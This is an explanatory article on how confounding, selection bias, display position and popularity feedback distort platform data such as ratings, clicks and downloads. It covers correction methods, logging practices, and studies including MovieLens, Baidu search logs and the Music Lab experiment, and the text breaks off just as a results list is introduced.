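# Confounding in data from online platforms: how selection, popularity and self-chosen raters mislead trained models, and how to detect and correct it

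## How platforms and users decide what a dataset contains

Online platforms record people's clicks, star ratings, votes, reviews and posts. Companies and researchers use these records to train models, which are programs that learn from past cases to predict new ones. A recommender system, for example, predicts which films or songs a person will like and puts those at the top of the page. Developers of language models also rely partly on votes that people chose to cast when they train and rank their systems. The records are cheap and plentiful, but they exist only because a platform showed something and a person responded, and both steps affect what the data contain.

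The choices of platforms and users distort a dataset through confounding and selection bias. Confounding occurs when some factor influences both what people saw and how they responded. It can make the two look causally linked when they are not, or make a real link look stronger or weaker than it is. Selection bias occurs when a case's chance of entering the data depends on its features or outcomes. Confounding and selection bias often occur together, and a model trained on the distorted data can be accurate about a platform's active users but wrong about everyone else.

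### Three gates

A person's opinion of a film enters a dataset only after three steps. The platform must show the person the film, which researchers call exposure, and the person must then watch it and rate it. If any step doesn't happen, the rating is left blank, and the blank doesn't show which step was missed.

University libraries often treat an ebook nobody opened as one nobody wanted. In *Retrievable but Unencountered*, Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026) describe a collection at Hacettepe University in Turkey where readers could open any of 35,624 titles. The library has no recorded use for 33,162 of them. For each of these, it could be that no screen ever displayed the title, that it appeared and nobody noticed, that a reader noticed it and moved on, or that someone read it through a channel the library didn't count. Only a reader who noticed the title and moved on has expressed a preference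 against it. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias found no standard library measure that records when a title appears on a screen, so nobody can tell these cases apart afterwards.

Where a site has its own recommender, exposure is far from neutral. MovieLens is a film-rating site whose data researchers use very widely to test recommenders. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, traced how a rating gets into it. A new user spreads points over groups of films, and the site answers with a page of mostly well-known titles from a restricted pool. After 15 ratings the user gets the full system, which orders films by a score: nine parts predicted liking to one part popularity, measured by the number of ratings in the past year. So films that already have ratings collect more. Nearly half of the users in the sample entered all their ratings within a single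 day, working down the pages the site gave them. Fan and colleagues conclude that the dataset records how users deal with MovieLens, which is a different thing from how they deal with films. (Users can also search for a title, a route the analysis leaves out.)

Users control the other two gates. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that people typically watch and rate the films they like and seldom rate the ones they do not.

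### A film that half the audience likes

An invented example shows the effect of exposure alone. A platform has 200 users, 100 of whom are fans of a genre. Of the fans, 80% would like a certain film, compared with 20% of the other users. The platform guesses who the fans are and shows the film to 90 of them and 10 of the others. For simplicity, everyone shown the film watches it and rates it honestly.

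| | People | Would like the film | Saw it | Saw it and like it | Did not see it but would like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 | 8 |
| Others | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The film's approval is 74% in the ratings, but the true figure is 50%. Being a fan is the confounder because it raises the chance of seeing the film and, separately, the chance of liking it. Seeing the film has no effect on approval, which is 80% among fans and 20% among the others, whether or not they saw it. But someone who compared the 100 viewers with the 100 non-viewers would find 74% approval against 26%, and might wrongly conclude that seeing the film makes people like it.

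Something similar happens on the short-video app Kuaishou. The app sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a fixed pool. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared recommended and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched an average of 34% of a video's length when the app recommended it and 13% when it was drawn at random. About a quarter of the gap in category averages came from the app showing some videos more than others. The rest appeared within individual videos, which people watched for longer when the app chose who saw them and when. The paper does not present this as a causal breakdown, and the logs lack each video's position in the list, which may also matter. The order of the 38 content categories changed much less than their averages did, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the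 same order in both logs.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The 24 points of error in the film example result from the platform's rule for picking viewers. Such a distortion is "by design" in the sense that it comes from how the system works, whether or not anybody wanted it. If the platform grows to two million users and shows the film to 900,000 fans and 100,000 others, approval among viewers is still 74%, but the margin of error given by a standard formula falls from about nine percentage points to less than a tenth of one. The analyst is then very confident in an estimate that is still wrong by 24 points.

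Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The arithmetic behind it is short:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people on record, and σ measures how much their answers vary. ρ is the correlation between being on record and giving a certain answer, with 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one. In the film example, ρ is 0.48, the square root is 1 and σ is 0.5, which multiply to 0.24, or 24 points. Collecting more records by the same rule does not change ρ. The square root approaches zero only as the platform gets close to recording everybody.

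In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied this formula to a survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. In May 2021 the survey's estimate of the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose was 17 percentage points above the official count. Estimates from a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the count. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey in April was about as accurate on this question as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

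Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), from the research group that ran the survey, objected in *Big data, big problems* that the survey does well at its intended goals and that the formula applies only to estimating a single figure for a whole population. Their objection is reasonable. As the Kuaishou categories show, data that get the level wrong can still put things in roughly the right order, but this has to be checked in each case. The survey's error on vaccination grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so its trend was also wrong.

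### Selection on a common effect

Confounding requires a common cause. Looking only at cases that share a common effect produces a different distortion, which can make two unrelated things correlated in the data.

Suppose that half of all posts are accurate, half are entertaining, and the two qualities are independent. Of 400 posts, 100 are accurate and entertaining, 100 accurate and dull, 100 inaccurate and entertaining, and 100 inaccurate and dull. A site keeps every post that is accurate or entertaining, so only the inaccurate, dull posts disappear. Half of the 200 remaining entertaining posts are accurate, compared with all 100 of the remaining dull ones. A model trained on the site's archive would learn that dull posts are always accurate, which is true in the archive but true of only half the dull posts in the original 400.

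Statisticians call the site's decision to keep a post a collider because two causal arrows run into it, one from accuracy and one from entertainment. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. If Britain had tested only front-line health workers and people ill enough to need a hospital early in the pandemic, the health workers would have seemed to get milder disease than the other people tested, even if their work exposed them to more virus and made them sicker on average. This is because the comparison would have left out everyone else with mild symptoms.

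*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an epidemiology primer, explains that failing to adjust for a confounder can mislead an analyst, and so can adjusting for a collider. In the film example, looking at fans and others separately removes the false link. In the posts example, the analyst has in effect already adjusted for a collider by having only the posts that the site kept, and sorting those posts further will not bring back the missing quarter.

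### Propensity, overlap and kinds of missing data

Propensity helps describe how bad a dataset is. It is the probability that a given case, such as one user's rating of one film, is recorded. In the film example, it is 0.9 for fans and 0.1 for the others.

If every case has the same propensity, which is almost never true of platform data, the data are missing completely at random. The blanks then only shrink the sample, and an ordinary average over the recorded cases is correct apart from chance error.

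Data are missing not at random when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything else on record. Whether the film ratings fit that description depends on which columns the dataset has. If one column records who is a fan, an analyst can correct the ratings, because fans who saw the film like it exactly as often as fans who did not would. The analyst can work out approval for each group, weight each by its true share of one half, and recover the true approval rate of 50%. Statisticians call this milder condition "missing at random", which can be confusing because fans and non-fans have different chances of being recorded. Without the fan column, the ratings are missing not at random, because a person who would like the film has a 74% chance of being on record, a person who would not has a 26% chance, and nothing left in the data accounts for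 the difference.

The decision to rate can cause the same problem even when the dataset still records who is a fan. If viewers who like the film are twice as likely to rate it as those who don't, approval among raters rises from 74% to about 85%. Splitting by fandom no longer corrects this, because approval is about 89% among the fans who rated but 80% among all fans.

Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of case about which the model must answer had some chance of entering the data. The film example barely meets this condition, because only ten non-fans saw the film. If the platform had shown it only to fans, the ratings would hold no information about anyone else. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each recorded case by one divided by its propensity, could not correct this, because there would be no ratings from non-fans to weight. The method of Schnabel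 and colleagues assumes that every propensity is above zero, which is false when a platform never shows a film to some group.

### Why the held-out test comes out clean

Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and scoring the model's predictions on the part set aside. This held-out test is good for detecting when a model has memorised its training cases, but it can't detect selection bias, because the platform and its users selected the held-out cases in the same way as the training cases.

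In the film example, we could train a model on 80 of the 100 viewers and test it on the other 20. With no column for fandom, the model learns that about 74% of people like the film. About 74% of the held-out viewers do like it, allowing for sampling error, so the model passes the test. But only 26% of the 100 people who never saw the film would like it. The prediction is 48 points too high for them, and the test misses this error because it includes only viewers.

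Marlin (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, explains that the biases in training and testing complement each other and cancel out. To address this, Marlin collected a separate test set of ratings for randomly chosen songs.

A held-out test can give the worse of two models the better score. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with a table of film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they knew every true rating. They then hid about 95% of the table, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to stay visible than a four- or five-star one, a pattern close to that of real MovieLens data. They compared two sets of predictions. The first was correct except that it predicted five stars for a number of one-star ratings. The second made the same number of errors, but on four-star ratings, so each error was much smaller. Over the whole table, the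 first set's average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. Over the visible ratings, the first set's average error was 0.011 stars and the second's was 0.173. The first set scored better there because almost all the ratings it got wrong were hidden.

How often this happens with real models is less certain. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked around a hundred model configurations on each of two datasets, first by ordinary held-out tests and then against much fuller records of what users thought or watched. They measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). On MovieLens, agreement ranged from about zero to 0.43, depending on the design of the test. On KuaiRec, a set of Kuaishou viewing records, it was negative under every design,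 between −0.17 and −0.59, so anyone who picked a model by its held-out score would have tended to pick a poor one. Selection is probably not the whole explanation. The KuaiRec test ignored the order of events and treated viewing time as a rating, which may have hurt some models, and the fuller MovieLens record comes from only 51 people. Parajuli and colleagues did not separate these influences.

### Uses in which the distortion does no harm

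Selection does not mislead a model that is used only on cases selected in the same way. If the platform keeps choosing nine fans for every non-fan, then 74, not 50, is the right estimate of how many of the next 100 viewers will like the film. The model trained on the archive of posts is also safe as long as it is applied only to posts that the site has kept by the same rule. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model built in London to predict who tests positive for COVID-19. It will work in the North East of England if people get tested for the same reasons in both places, but it will underperform if someone uses it to predict who is infected, including among people who haven't been tested.

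Recommender systems have trouble meeting this condition because a new model usually changes what the platform shows. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, simulated how a team can break it by accident. The team's click model uses one fact about each user and is retrained every day on the previous day's log. For one day the team deploys a version that also uses a second fact, then drops that fact to save engineering effort. The latest log contains recommendations that depended on the second fact, which the model no longer uses, so the fact has become a confounder. The click rate falls the next day and recovers once a new log replaces that one. If the team runs the two versions side by side and trains both on their combined log, the version without the second fact keeps losing clicks until the comparison ends.

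## Tracing how each record entered the data

In the simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the team lost clicks because it left out of its new model information that the previous day's recommendations had depended on. Anyone who had written down what each version used could have predicted the loss, so tracing is the first step in working with platform data. An analyst lists every decision that affected what entered the dataset, notes what each one depended on, draws these dependencies as a causal graph, and checks that the model is trained on those same inputs.

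### Listing the decisions

The list is usually longer than people expect. The random showings on Kuaishou described above come from a public log called KuaiRand, and Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to reconstruct how a record entered their comparison.

| Decision | Who or what made it | What it depended on | Missing from the public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which videos could appear at random | Kuaishou | A filter against spam such as advertisements, which left 7,583 videos | |
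| Which lists received a random video | Kuaishou | A fixed probability | The probability |
| Which recommended video it replaced | Chance | Nothing | The replaced video |
| Which other videos people saw, and in what order | The app's recommender | Its predictions | Each video's position |
| Which records to publish | The makers of the dataset | Whether the video was in the random pool | Views of all other videos |
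| Which users to compare | Zhang and colleagues | Whether ordinary recommendations had shown the user at least five categories | |

The last rule alone removed about half of the users who had seen ordinary recommendations, so the results don't describe Kuaishou's users as a whole. The gaps in the right-hand column also limit analyses of the log, such as separating a video's appeal from the effect of its place in the list.

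### From the list to a graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a recommender, let *a* be the item the system shows and *c* the click. Let x1 be a feature of the visit that the model uses, such as the visitor's device, and x2 another feature, such as whether the visitor has read the site's gardening pages. Arrows run from *a*, x1 and x2 to *c* because all three affect whether the visitor clicks. If x1 and x2 are related, an arrow also connects them. The remaining arrows, taken from the list of decisions, run to *a* from every feature the display rule used.

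The analyst wants to know how *a* affects *c*. But *a* and *c* can also be correlated through a backdoor path, which is a path that starts with an arrow pointing into *a*. If the site shows garden tools mainly to gardeners, then *a* ← *x2* → *c* is a backdoor path, and the tools will get many clicks partly because of who saw them.

Under the backdoor criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the set blocks every backdoor path and includes nothing the display caused. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it. A path through a collider is already blocked, but holding the collider fixed opens it, as happened in the archive of accurate and entertaining posts. The second condition rules out adjusting for, say, how long the visitor spent on the item's page, since that would remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

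If the display rule used only x1, every backdoor path passes through x1. The model has x1, so it can safely ignore x2, even though x2 affects clicks. If the rule used x2 as well, the path a ← x2 → c is open, and a model without x2 needs this correction:

P(c | do(a), x1) = Σ P(c | a, x1, x2) × P(x2 | x1), summed over every value of x2

The left side is the probability of a click if the system shows item *a* to everyone with feature x1, whatever their x2. The "do" means that the system sets the item, rather than that we observe it in the log. On the right, P(c | a, x1, x2) is the click rate of item *a* among logged visits with features x1 and x2, and P(x2 | x1) is the share of all visitors with x1 who also have x2. The formula needs overlap, which means the log must contain some showings of the item to each kind of visitor.

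### Five days at an online shop

An invented shop shows each visitor either garden tools or an umbrella. It has 10,000 phone visitors a day, so x1 (the device) is the same for all of them. The 2,000 gardeners, identified by x2, click on the tools 12% of the time, and the other 8,000 visitors do so 1% of the time. Both groups click on the umbrella 4% of the time. From Day 1 the shop follows its model on 90% of visits and picks at random on the rest, so the item that the model ranks lower still appears on 5% of visits. Each night the team trains a new model on that day's log, following the order of steps in Merkov and colleagues' story.

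| Day | Item shown on most visits | Clicks | Tools' click rate in the log | Features in that night's model | What the new model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | 360 | 3.2% | x1 | Umbrella for everyone |
| 1 | Umbrella for everyone | 396 | 3.2% | x1 and x2 | Tools for gardeners, umbrella for others |
| 2 | Tools for gardeners, umbrella for others | 540 | 10.1% | x1 | Tools for everyone |
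| 3 | Tools for everyone | 324 | 3.2% | x1 | Umbrella for everyone |
| 4 | Umbrella for everyone | 396 | 3.2% | x1 | Umbrella for everyone |

On Day 0 the display depends on nothing, so there is no backdoor path and the model can leave out x2. On Day 1 the display depends only on x1, which the model has. The model that includes x2 then raises clicks to 540 on Day 2, and the shop could keep using it without confounding because it has both features.

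The problem starts when the team drops x2 to save engineering costs and goes back to the method that worked on Day 0. In Day 2's log, 1,900 of the 2,300 people who saw the tools were gardeners, so the tools' click rate is 10.1%. The model uses this as the rate for phone visitors in general and recommends tools to everyone. On Day 3 the shop gets fewer clicks than it did when it showed items at random. A held-out test on Day 2's visits would have confirmed the 10.1%. Applied to the same log, the adjustment formula gives 12% × 0.2 + 1% × 0.8 = 3.2% for the tools, which is below the umbrella's 4%.

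Merkov and colleagues established the mechanism by simulating the drop and recovery with two features of five states each, ten items to choose from and 400,000 samples. They base their claim that the problem is "pervasive" on how routine the practices behind it are, and they report no measurement from a live system.

Statistical checks on a log do little to reveal which inputs determined what users were shown. Before reusing a log, engineers often check that each item appears as often as its display probability implies and that inverse propensity weights behave as expected on average. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows that a log can pass both checks with a crucial feature missing. In its example, one item pleases every member of a minority and nobody else, another pleases 70% of all users, and the system usually shows each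 user the better of the two. An analyst who doesn't know who belongs to the minority estimates each display probability from the item's overall frequency. The checks pass because those frequencies are correct on average. But across two million simulated records, the weighted estimate wrongly ranked the minority's item first unless the system's choices had been fairly random. Nobody can test for a missing common cause without extra data or assumptions, so the list of inputs has to come from the people or code that made the decisions.

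Once the team knows about the problem, it can wait until the log no longer reflects x2. The shop loses 72 clicks on Day 3 by doing this. A team that trains on a month of logs would have to wait much longer, unless it discarded the older records. The team could also keep x2 in the training data and average over it with the adjustment formula, which avoids the Day 3 loss. This requires a larger click model, a second model of how x2 varies with x1, and a sum over all of x2's values, which Merkov and colleagues call "rather unpalatable to practitioners". The team could also use inverse propensity weighting, but the estimates can be very noisy.

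### Tests that share a log

Waiting doesn't work while another version that uses x2 is still running. Companies compare versions with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one version. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising auctions, reports that training both versions on the pooled log is standard practice.

Suppose the shop gives half its visitors a model with x2 and half a model without it. Once the model without x2 switches to showing tools to everyone, the tools' click rate in the pooled log is 4.5%, still above the umbrella's 4%, so that model makes the same mistake every night, as it did in the simulation by Merkov and colleagues. The measured gain from x2 is then 216 extra clicks per 10,000 visits, but the true gain over a properly trained model without x2 is 144. The model with x2 is unaffected because it has every input to both display rules.

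Pooling can also make a new version look worse than it is. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a platform that trains on everyone's feedback, explains that the control group gets part of any improvement, which shrinks the measured difference. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) describe a thumbnail redesign that launched in two phases. Tests before either phase showed no significant effect, and tests after both showed a gain. In the meantime, creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, so shared training data may not explain the change.

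Training each version only on its own users' records removes the confounding but leaves each model with less data. Zheng and Zhao also warn that the infrastructure this needs can make it "prohibitively expensive" at scale. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds that having less data may hurt one version more than the other, which would bias the comparison again. This is especially likely when the groups differ in size, so a company can reduce the problem by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis.

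Brennan and colleagues tried two other designs. One assigns whole clusters of similar users to the same version, so that most of the records relevant to a user come from that user's own version. The other divides the items as well as the users, so each version has fewer items to recommend. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, both designs reduced the error, as did separate logs. Dividing users and items worked best. Clustering worked least well, though it didn't introduce a new error in the opposite direction. Its main drawback was less precise estimates.

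Brennan and colleagues also found signs of leakage on a large live recommender. Some countries received a new version that promoted recently published content. Users also began consuming more recent content in countries that kept the old version but where people engaged with much the same content as users in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence.

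A compromise is to share only some records between models. Oh and colleagues simulated ad auctions in which one model used 20 of 100 user features and another used 50. They measured how far the 50-feature model's choices were from those of a copy trained entirely on its own traffic. The distance, in thousandths, was 6.61 when the two models shared one log and 0.80 when each had its own. It fell to 0.51 when the 50-feature model also trained on the 22% of the other model's records where both would have picked the same ad. A live test with one advertiser also favoured filtering records this way, but it compared the methods for only three days, and the margins of error for cost per click all overlapped.

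### Models that divide one decision

A shop that wants sales needs to show items that people will click on and then buy. The chance that someone does both is the chance of a click multiplied by the chance of a sale after a click, so companies often have one team model clicks and another model sales. If the teams choose different features, the item displayed depends on both sets, and each model lacks some of the features that determined the display. Merkov and colleagues derived this from the causal graph but did not simulate it. The problem does not go away with time, because each day's display again depends on both sets.

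Teams have a good reason to give the sales model fewer features. It can train only on visits that led to a click, and with so few records a simpler model gives steadier predictions. Giving both models the full set of features removes the confounding but makes the sales model's predictions noisier.

The same difficulty arises when one part of a system decides whether to show a recommendation and another decides which one. Merkov and colleagues propose fitting a single click model that includes both decisions and all the features. If engineering limits require two simple rules, the team can then search for the pair that performs best according to that model. This approach requires a larger model and an extra round of optimisation.

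### How much a platform can log

Confounding ought to be easier to avoid on online platforms than in medicine or economics. Merkov and colleagues point out that a recommender has access to everything that led to its past recommendations, so in principle its owner can record it all and adjust for whatever matters. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that if the owner also randomises the display with known probabilities, this rules out hidden common causes of display and response.

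In large systems, though, no single component makes the final choice. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at Meta-scale platforms, auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules change the result after a model has ranked the ads. The logs don't capture those changes, and the paper describes display probabilities as "typically neither logged nor well-defined".

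Human editors cause a similar problem. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN homepage. Editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would then pair the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's own choice. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers corrupted a day of MSN training records and compared a model's apparent performance in training with its performance on uncorrupted test records. With correct data, the two agreed to within 5%. Overriding 10% of the choices made them differ by a factor of 3. Replacing a fifth of the browsing histories with default values made them differ by a factor of 1.2, and including the chosen story as an input by a factor of 8.7. These figures come from one site, but the researchers had seen all these errors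 in practice.

A platform can't log everything that influences its users' choices. A person may search for a film because a friend praised it, or rate only the films they loved. The platform records what it displayed but not the friend's praise, so the adjustment formula can't sum over it. Such causes still belong in the graph, marked as unrecorded, because they determine what can be learned from the data. If the shop randomises its displays, it can learn which item gets more clicks, since a visitor who doesn't click still leaves a record, but it can't learn from ratings alone what people who never rated think.

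### What to record

"Logging often goes wrong in practice," warns the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). Agarwal and colleagues recommend writing the record at the moment of decision, because other processes may change the inputs soon afterwards. For each display, the log should contain:

- the version of the policy that made the choice, including the arm of any A/B test, so that an analyst can look up what it depended on
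- the candidate set, meaning every item the system could have shown, which separates items that lost from items that it never considered
- the item that finally appeared and its position, along with any change that an editor, auction or filter made
- the probability of displaying that item, calculated after those changes where possible
- every feature that any part of the system used, including features the current model ignores, with the values they had at the time
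- whether the site requested a response, and how, since silence after a request means something different from silence when nobody asked
- an identifier that links the display to any later response, and how long the system waited before counting no response as a "no", because otherwise items that attract quick clicks will look better than they are

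## Separating quality from placement and popularity in clicks and counts

A log like this records where each item appeared and who clicked on it. The click counts don't measure how good the items are, because people click more on whatever is near the top of a page and try more of what others have already chosen. An analyst can estimate and partly remove these effects if the platform varied its placements or recorded the steps between seeing an item and choosing it.

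### The position-based click model

A common way to model placement is to split a click into two events: the person looks at a slot on the page and then finds the item in it relevant. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define this position-based click model as a product:

P(click) = P(person looks at the slot) × P(person finds the item relevant)

The chance that someone looks at a result depends only on its slot, while relevance depends only on the item and the search query or, in a recommender, on the item and the user. The chance of looking is a propensity, because nobody can click on a result without looking at it.

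Suppose result A is in slot 1, which everybody looks at, and gets 30 clicks per 100 displays. Result B is in slot 5, which only 20% of people look at, and gets 12 clicks per 100 displays. Dividing clicks by the number of people who looked gives a corrected relevance of 30/100 = 0.30 for A and 12/20 = 0.60 for B, so B should rank above A despite getting fewer clicks.

Ordinary logs, however, don't record who looked. If 40% of people look at slot 5, B's relevance is 0.30, the same as A's. If 80% do, it is 0.15. All three explanations predict the same clicks, and as long as A stays in slot 1 and B in slot 5, collecting more clicks can't show which is right. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that standard methods return a single value for each quantity, with no indication of how reliable it is. Their own model gives a range of plausible values, but they show that its training could in theory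 shrink every range to a single point, so the widths are only a rough guide to reliability.

### Estimating who looks by swapping results

A search engine can measure how often people look at one slot relative to another by moving results at random. In the example, it would swap A and B on a random sample of visits. If A gets 30 clicks per 100 displays in slot 1 and 6 in slot 5, people are 6/30 = 20% as likely to look at slot 5 as at slot 1. A's relevance cancels out of this ratio because A is the same result in both slots and the visits were chosen at random. The swaps give only the ratio, not the share of people who look at each slot. If the search engine assumes that everybody looks at slot 1 when only 90% do, all the corrected relevances are too low by the same factor, so the order of the results stays the same.

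Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen position among the first 21. They then trained two rankers on three weeks of ordinary clicks. One counted every click equally, and the other used inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the estimated chance that a user looked at that position. They mixed the two rankers' results into a single list and counted the clicks on each ranker's results. The weighted ranker got more clicks on 95 queries, fewer on 60 and the same number on 102.

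In their simulations, the corrected ranker kept improving with more clicks, while the uncorrected one hardly improved. With few clicks, though, the uncorrected ranker did better, because the correction's large weights make estimates noisy. The simulations also showed that underestimating the chance that people look at a slot is worse than overestimating it. If 20% of people look at a slot and an analyst estimates 30%, the correction is too weak but still helps. An estimate of 5% gives each click there four times the correct weight and can do more harm than good.

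Swaps put worse results on top for some visitors. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) reports that companies also ration live experiments and often schedule them months ahead. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, also found swaps statistically inefficient. They propose using data from companies that already run several rankers, since different rankers often put the same result in different slots. One online marketplace did run random swaps, and *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (a 2022 report on that program) says the resulting estimates improved its rankings. Part of the benefit came through an input to the ranker. Sites often feed an item's past click rate into a model, and an item that was always on top has a high past click rate whether or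 not it is good.

Not every result has to appear in every slot. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) explains that if one result has appeared in slots 1 and 2 and another in slots 2 and 5, an analyst can work out the ratio between slots 1 and 5. The paper analyzes a model that companies often use and that is closely related to the position-based model. In it, one neural network estimates relevance from an item's features and another estimates the effect of the slot. With this kind of model, the same item doesn't need to have appeared in different slots if similar items have, because the model gives similar items similar relevance estimates.

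### What tests on Baidu's search logs found

Most tests of these corrections used simulated clicks until the Chinese search company Baidu released logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions. Researchers used the logs in a public competition in 2023. For a separate set of queries, experts rated how relevant each result was. The team that built the dataset found that four standard corrections did no better overall than using the raw clicks.

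Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected flaws in that comparison. For example, the original team had taken its position estimates from a software library instead of Baidu's data, and about a fifth of the results were placeholder entries. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and estimated the effect of position in four ways, all of which showed that people were much more likely to look at the top slots. Correcting for position then improved the prediction of clicks in every test, but it did not consistently improve the ranking as judged by the experts. The choice of input features and training objective made far more difference. When Hager and colleagues trained language models on the clicks from scratch, the best one used no correction. Rankings from BM25, an old keyword-matching formula that ignores clicks, were closer to the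 experts' judgments than those from any model they trained on clicks.

One explanation is that the position-based model leaves out too much of what people do. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found that only about 1.2% of Baidu sessions with a click had more than two clicks. People tend to stop once they have what they need, so they look at many relevant results without clicking them. Yu and colleagues built a correction that also allows for this and compared it with other corrections on about 485,000 sessions. They scored the rankings against the experts' order, with 1 for a perfect match.

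| What the training corrected for | Score on the top ten results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4948 |
| Position, using weights estimated beforehand | 0.4925 |
| Position, estimated together with relevance | 0.4952 |
| Position and clicks on the other results | 0.5002 |
| Position and people stopping once satisfied | 0.5020 |

Correcting for position alone made almost no difference. The richer models helped, but the largest gain was less than 0.01, and the best model gained mostly on rare queries.

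Baidu's ranker may also be too good for the correction to work well. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) approximated that ranker and found that it puts relevant results near the top, so position and relevance are correlated in the log. The 2025 analysis by Hager and colleagues shows that this correlation does no harm if the click model describes people's behaviour correctly. If the model's errors are larger in some slots than in others, a strong ranker amplifies them.

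The experts' ratings are an imperfect measure too. Experts judged results from far down Baidu's list of candidates, which were absent from the click-trained models' training data, and users may want something different from what an expert considers relevant. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on clicks with models trained on relevance labels written by a language model. The click-trained models ranked results better for frequent queries and worse for the rest. They seemed to detect signs of a page's authority and quality, which matter most when many pages match the query equally well. Clicks therefore contain information about quality that the text doesn't, at least for queries with many clicks.

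*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that practitioners have trouble telling whether a correction has worked. The Baidu tests suggest that better click predictions are evidence that a model has captured the effect of placement, but that finding out whether the ranking improved requires separate ratings or a live comparison like the one by Joachims and colleagues.

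### Two identical songs

A visible count creates a harder problem than a slot does, because each choice raises the count that the next person sees. Suppose two identical songs have one download each, and each new download goes to a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Each song has a 1/2 chance of getting the next download. If song 1 gets it, song 1 has two of the three downloads and a 2/3 chance of getting the one after that.

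Song 1 therefore gets both of the next two downloads with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Song 2 gets both with the same probability, and they get one each with the remaining probability of 1/3. The possible splits remain equally likely as downloads accumulate, so after 100 new downloads, each split from 100–0 to 0–100 has a probability of 1/101. In the long run, song 1's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. It is three quarters or more in a quarter of all histories and one quarter or less in another quarter, so in half of all histories, one of two identical songs gets at least three quarters of the downloads.

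Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. An analyst with data from a single history would see a large lead that hardly changes from month to month and could easily mistake it for a difference in quality.

### The Music Lab experiment

Each real platform has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories at once on Music Lab, a website they built. It offered 48 songs by bands so obscure that two music experts recognised none of them. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. A participant chose a song from the menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and decided whether to download it.

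The researchers ran two experiments of about 7,000 people each. In both, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to a version of the site without download counts and the rest to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds and in random order in the version without counts.

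Salganik and colleagues measured success by *m*, a song's share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has nearly everything:

G = Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S), summed over all pairs of songs *i* and *j*, counting both orders

S is the number of songs. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged the result over all songs. For the people who saw no counts, they split the group at random into two halves, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

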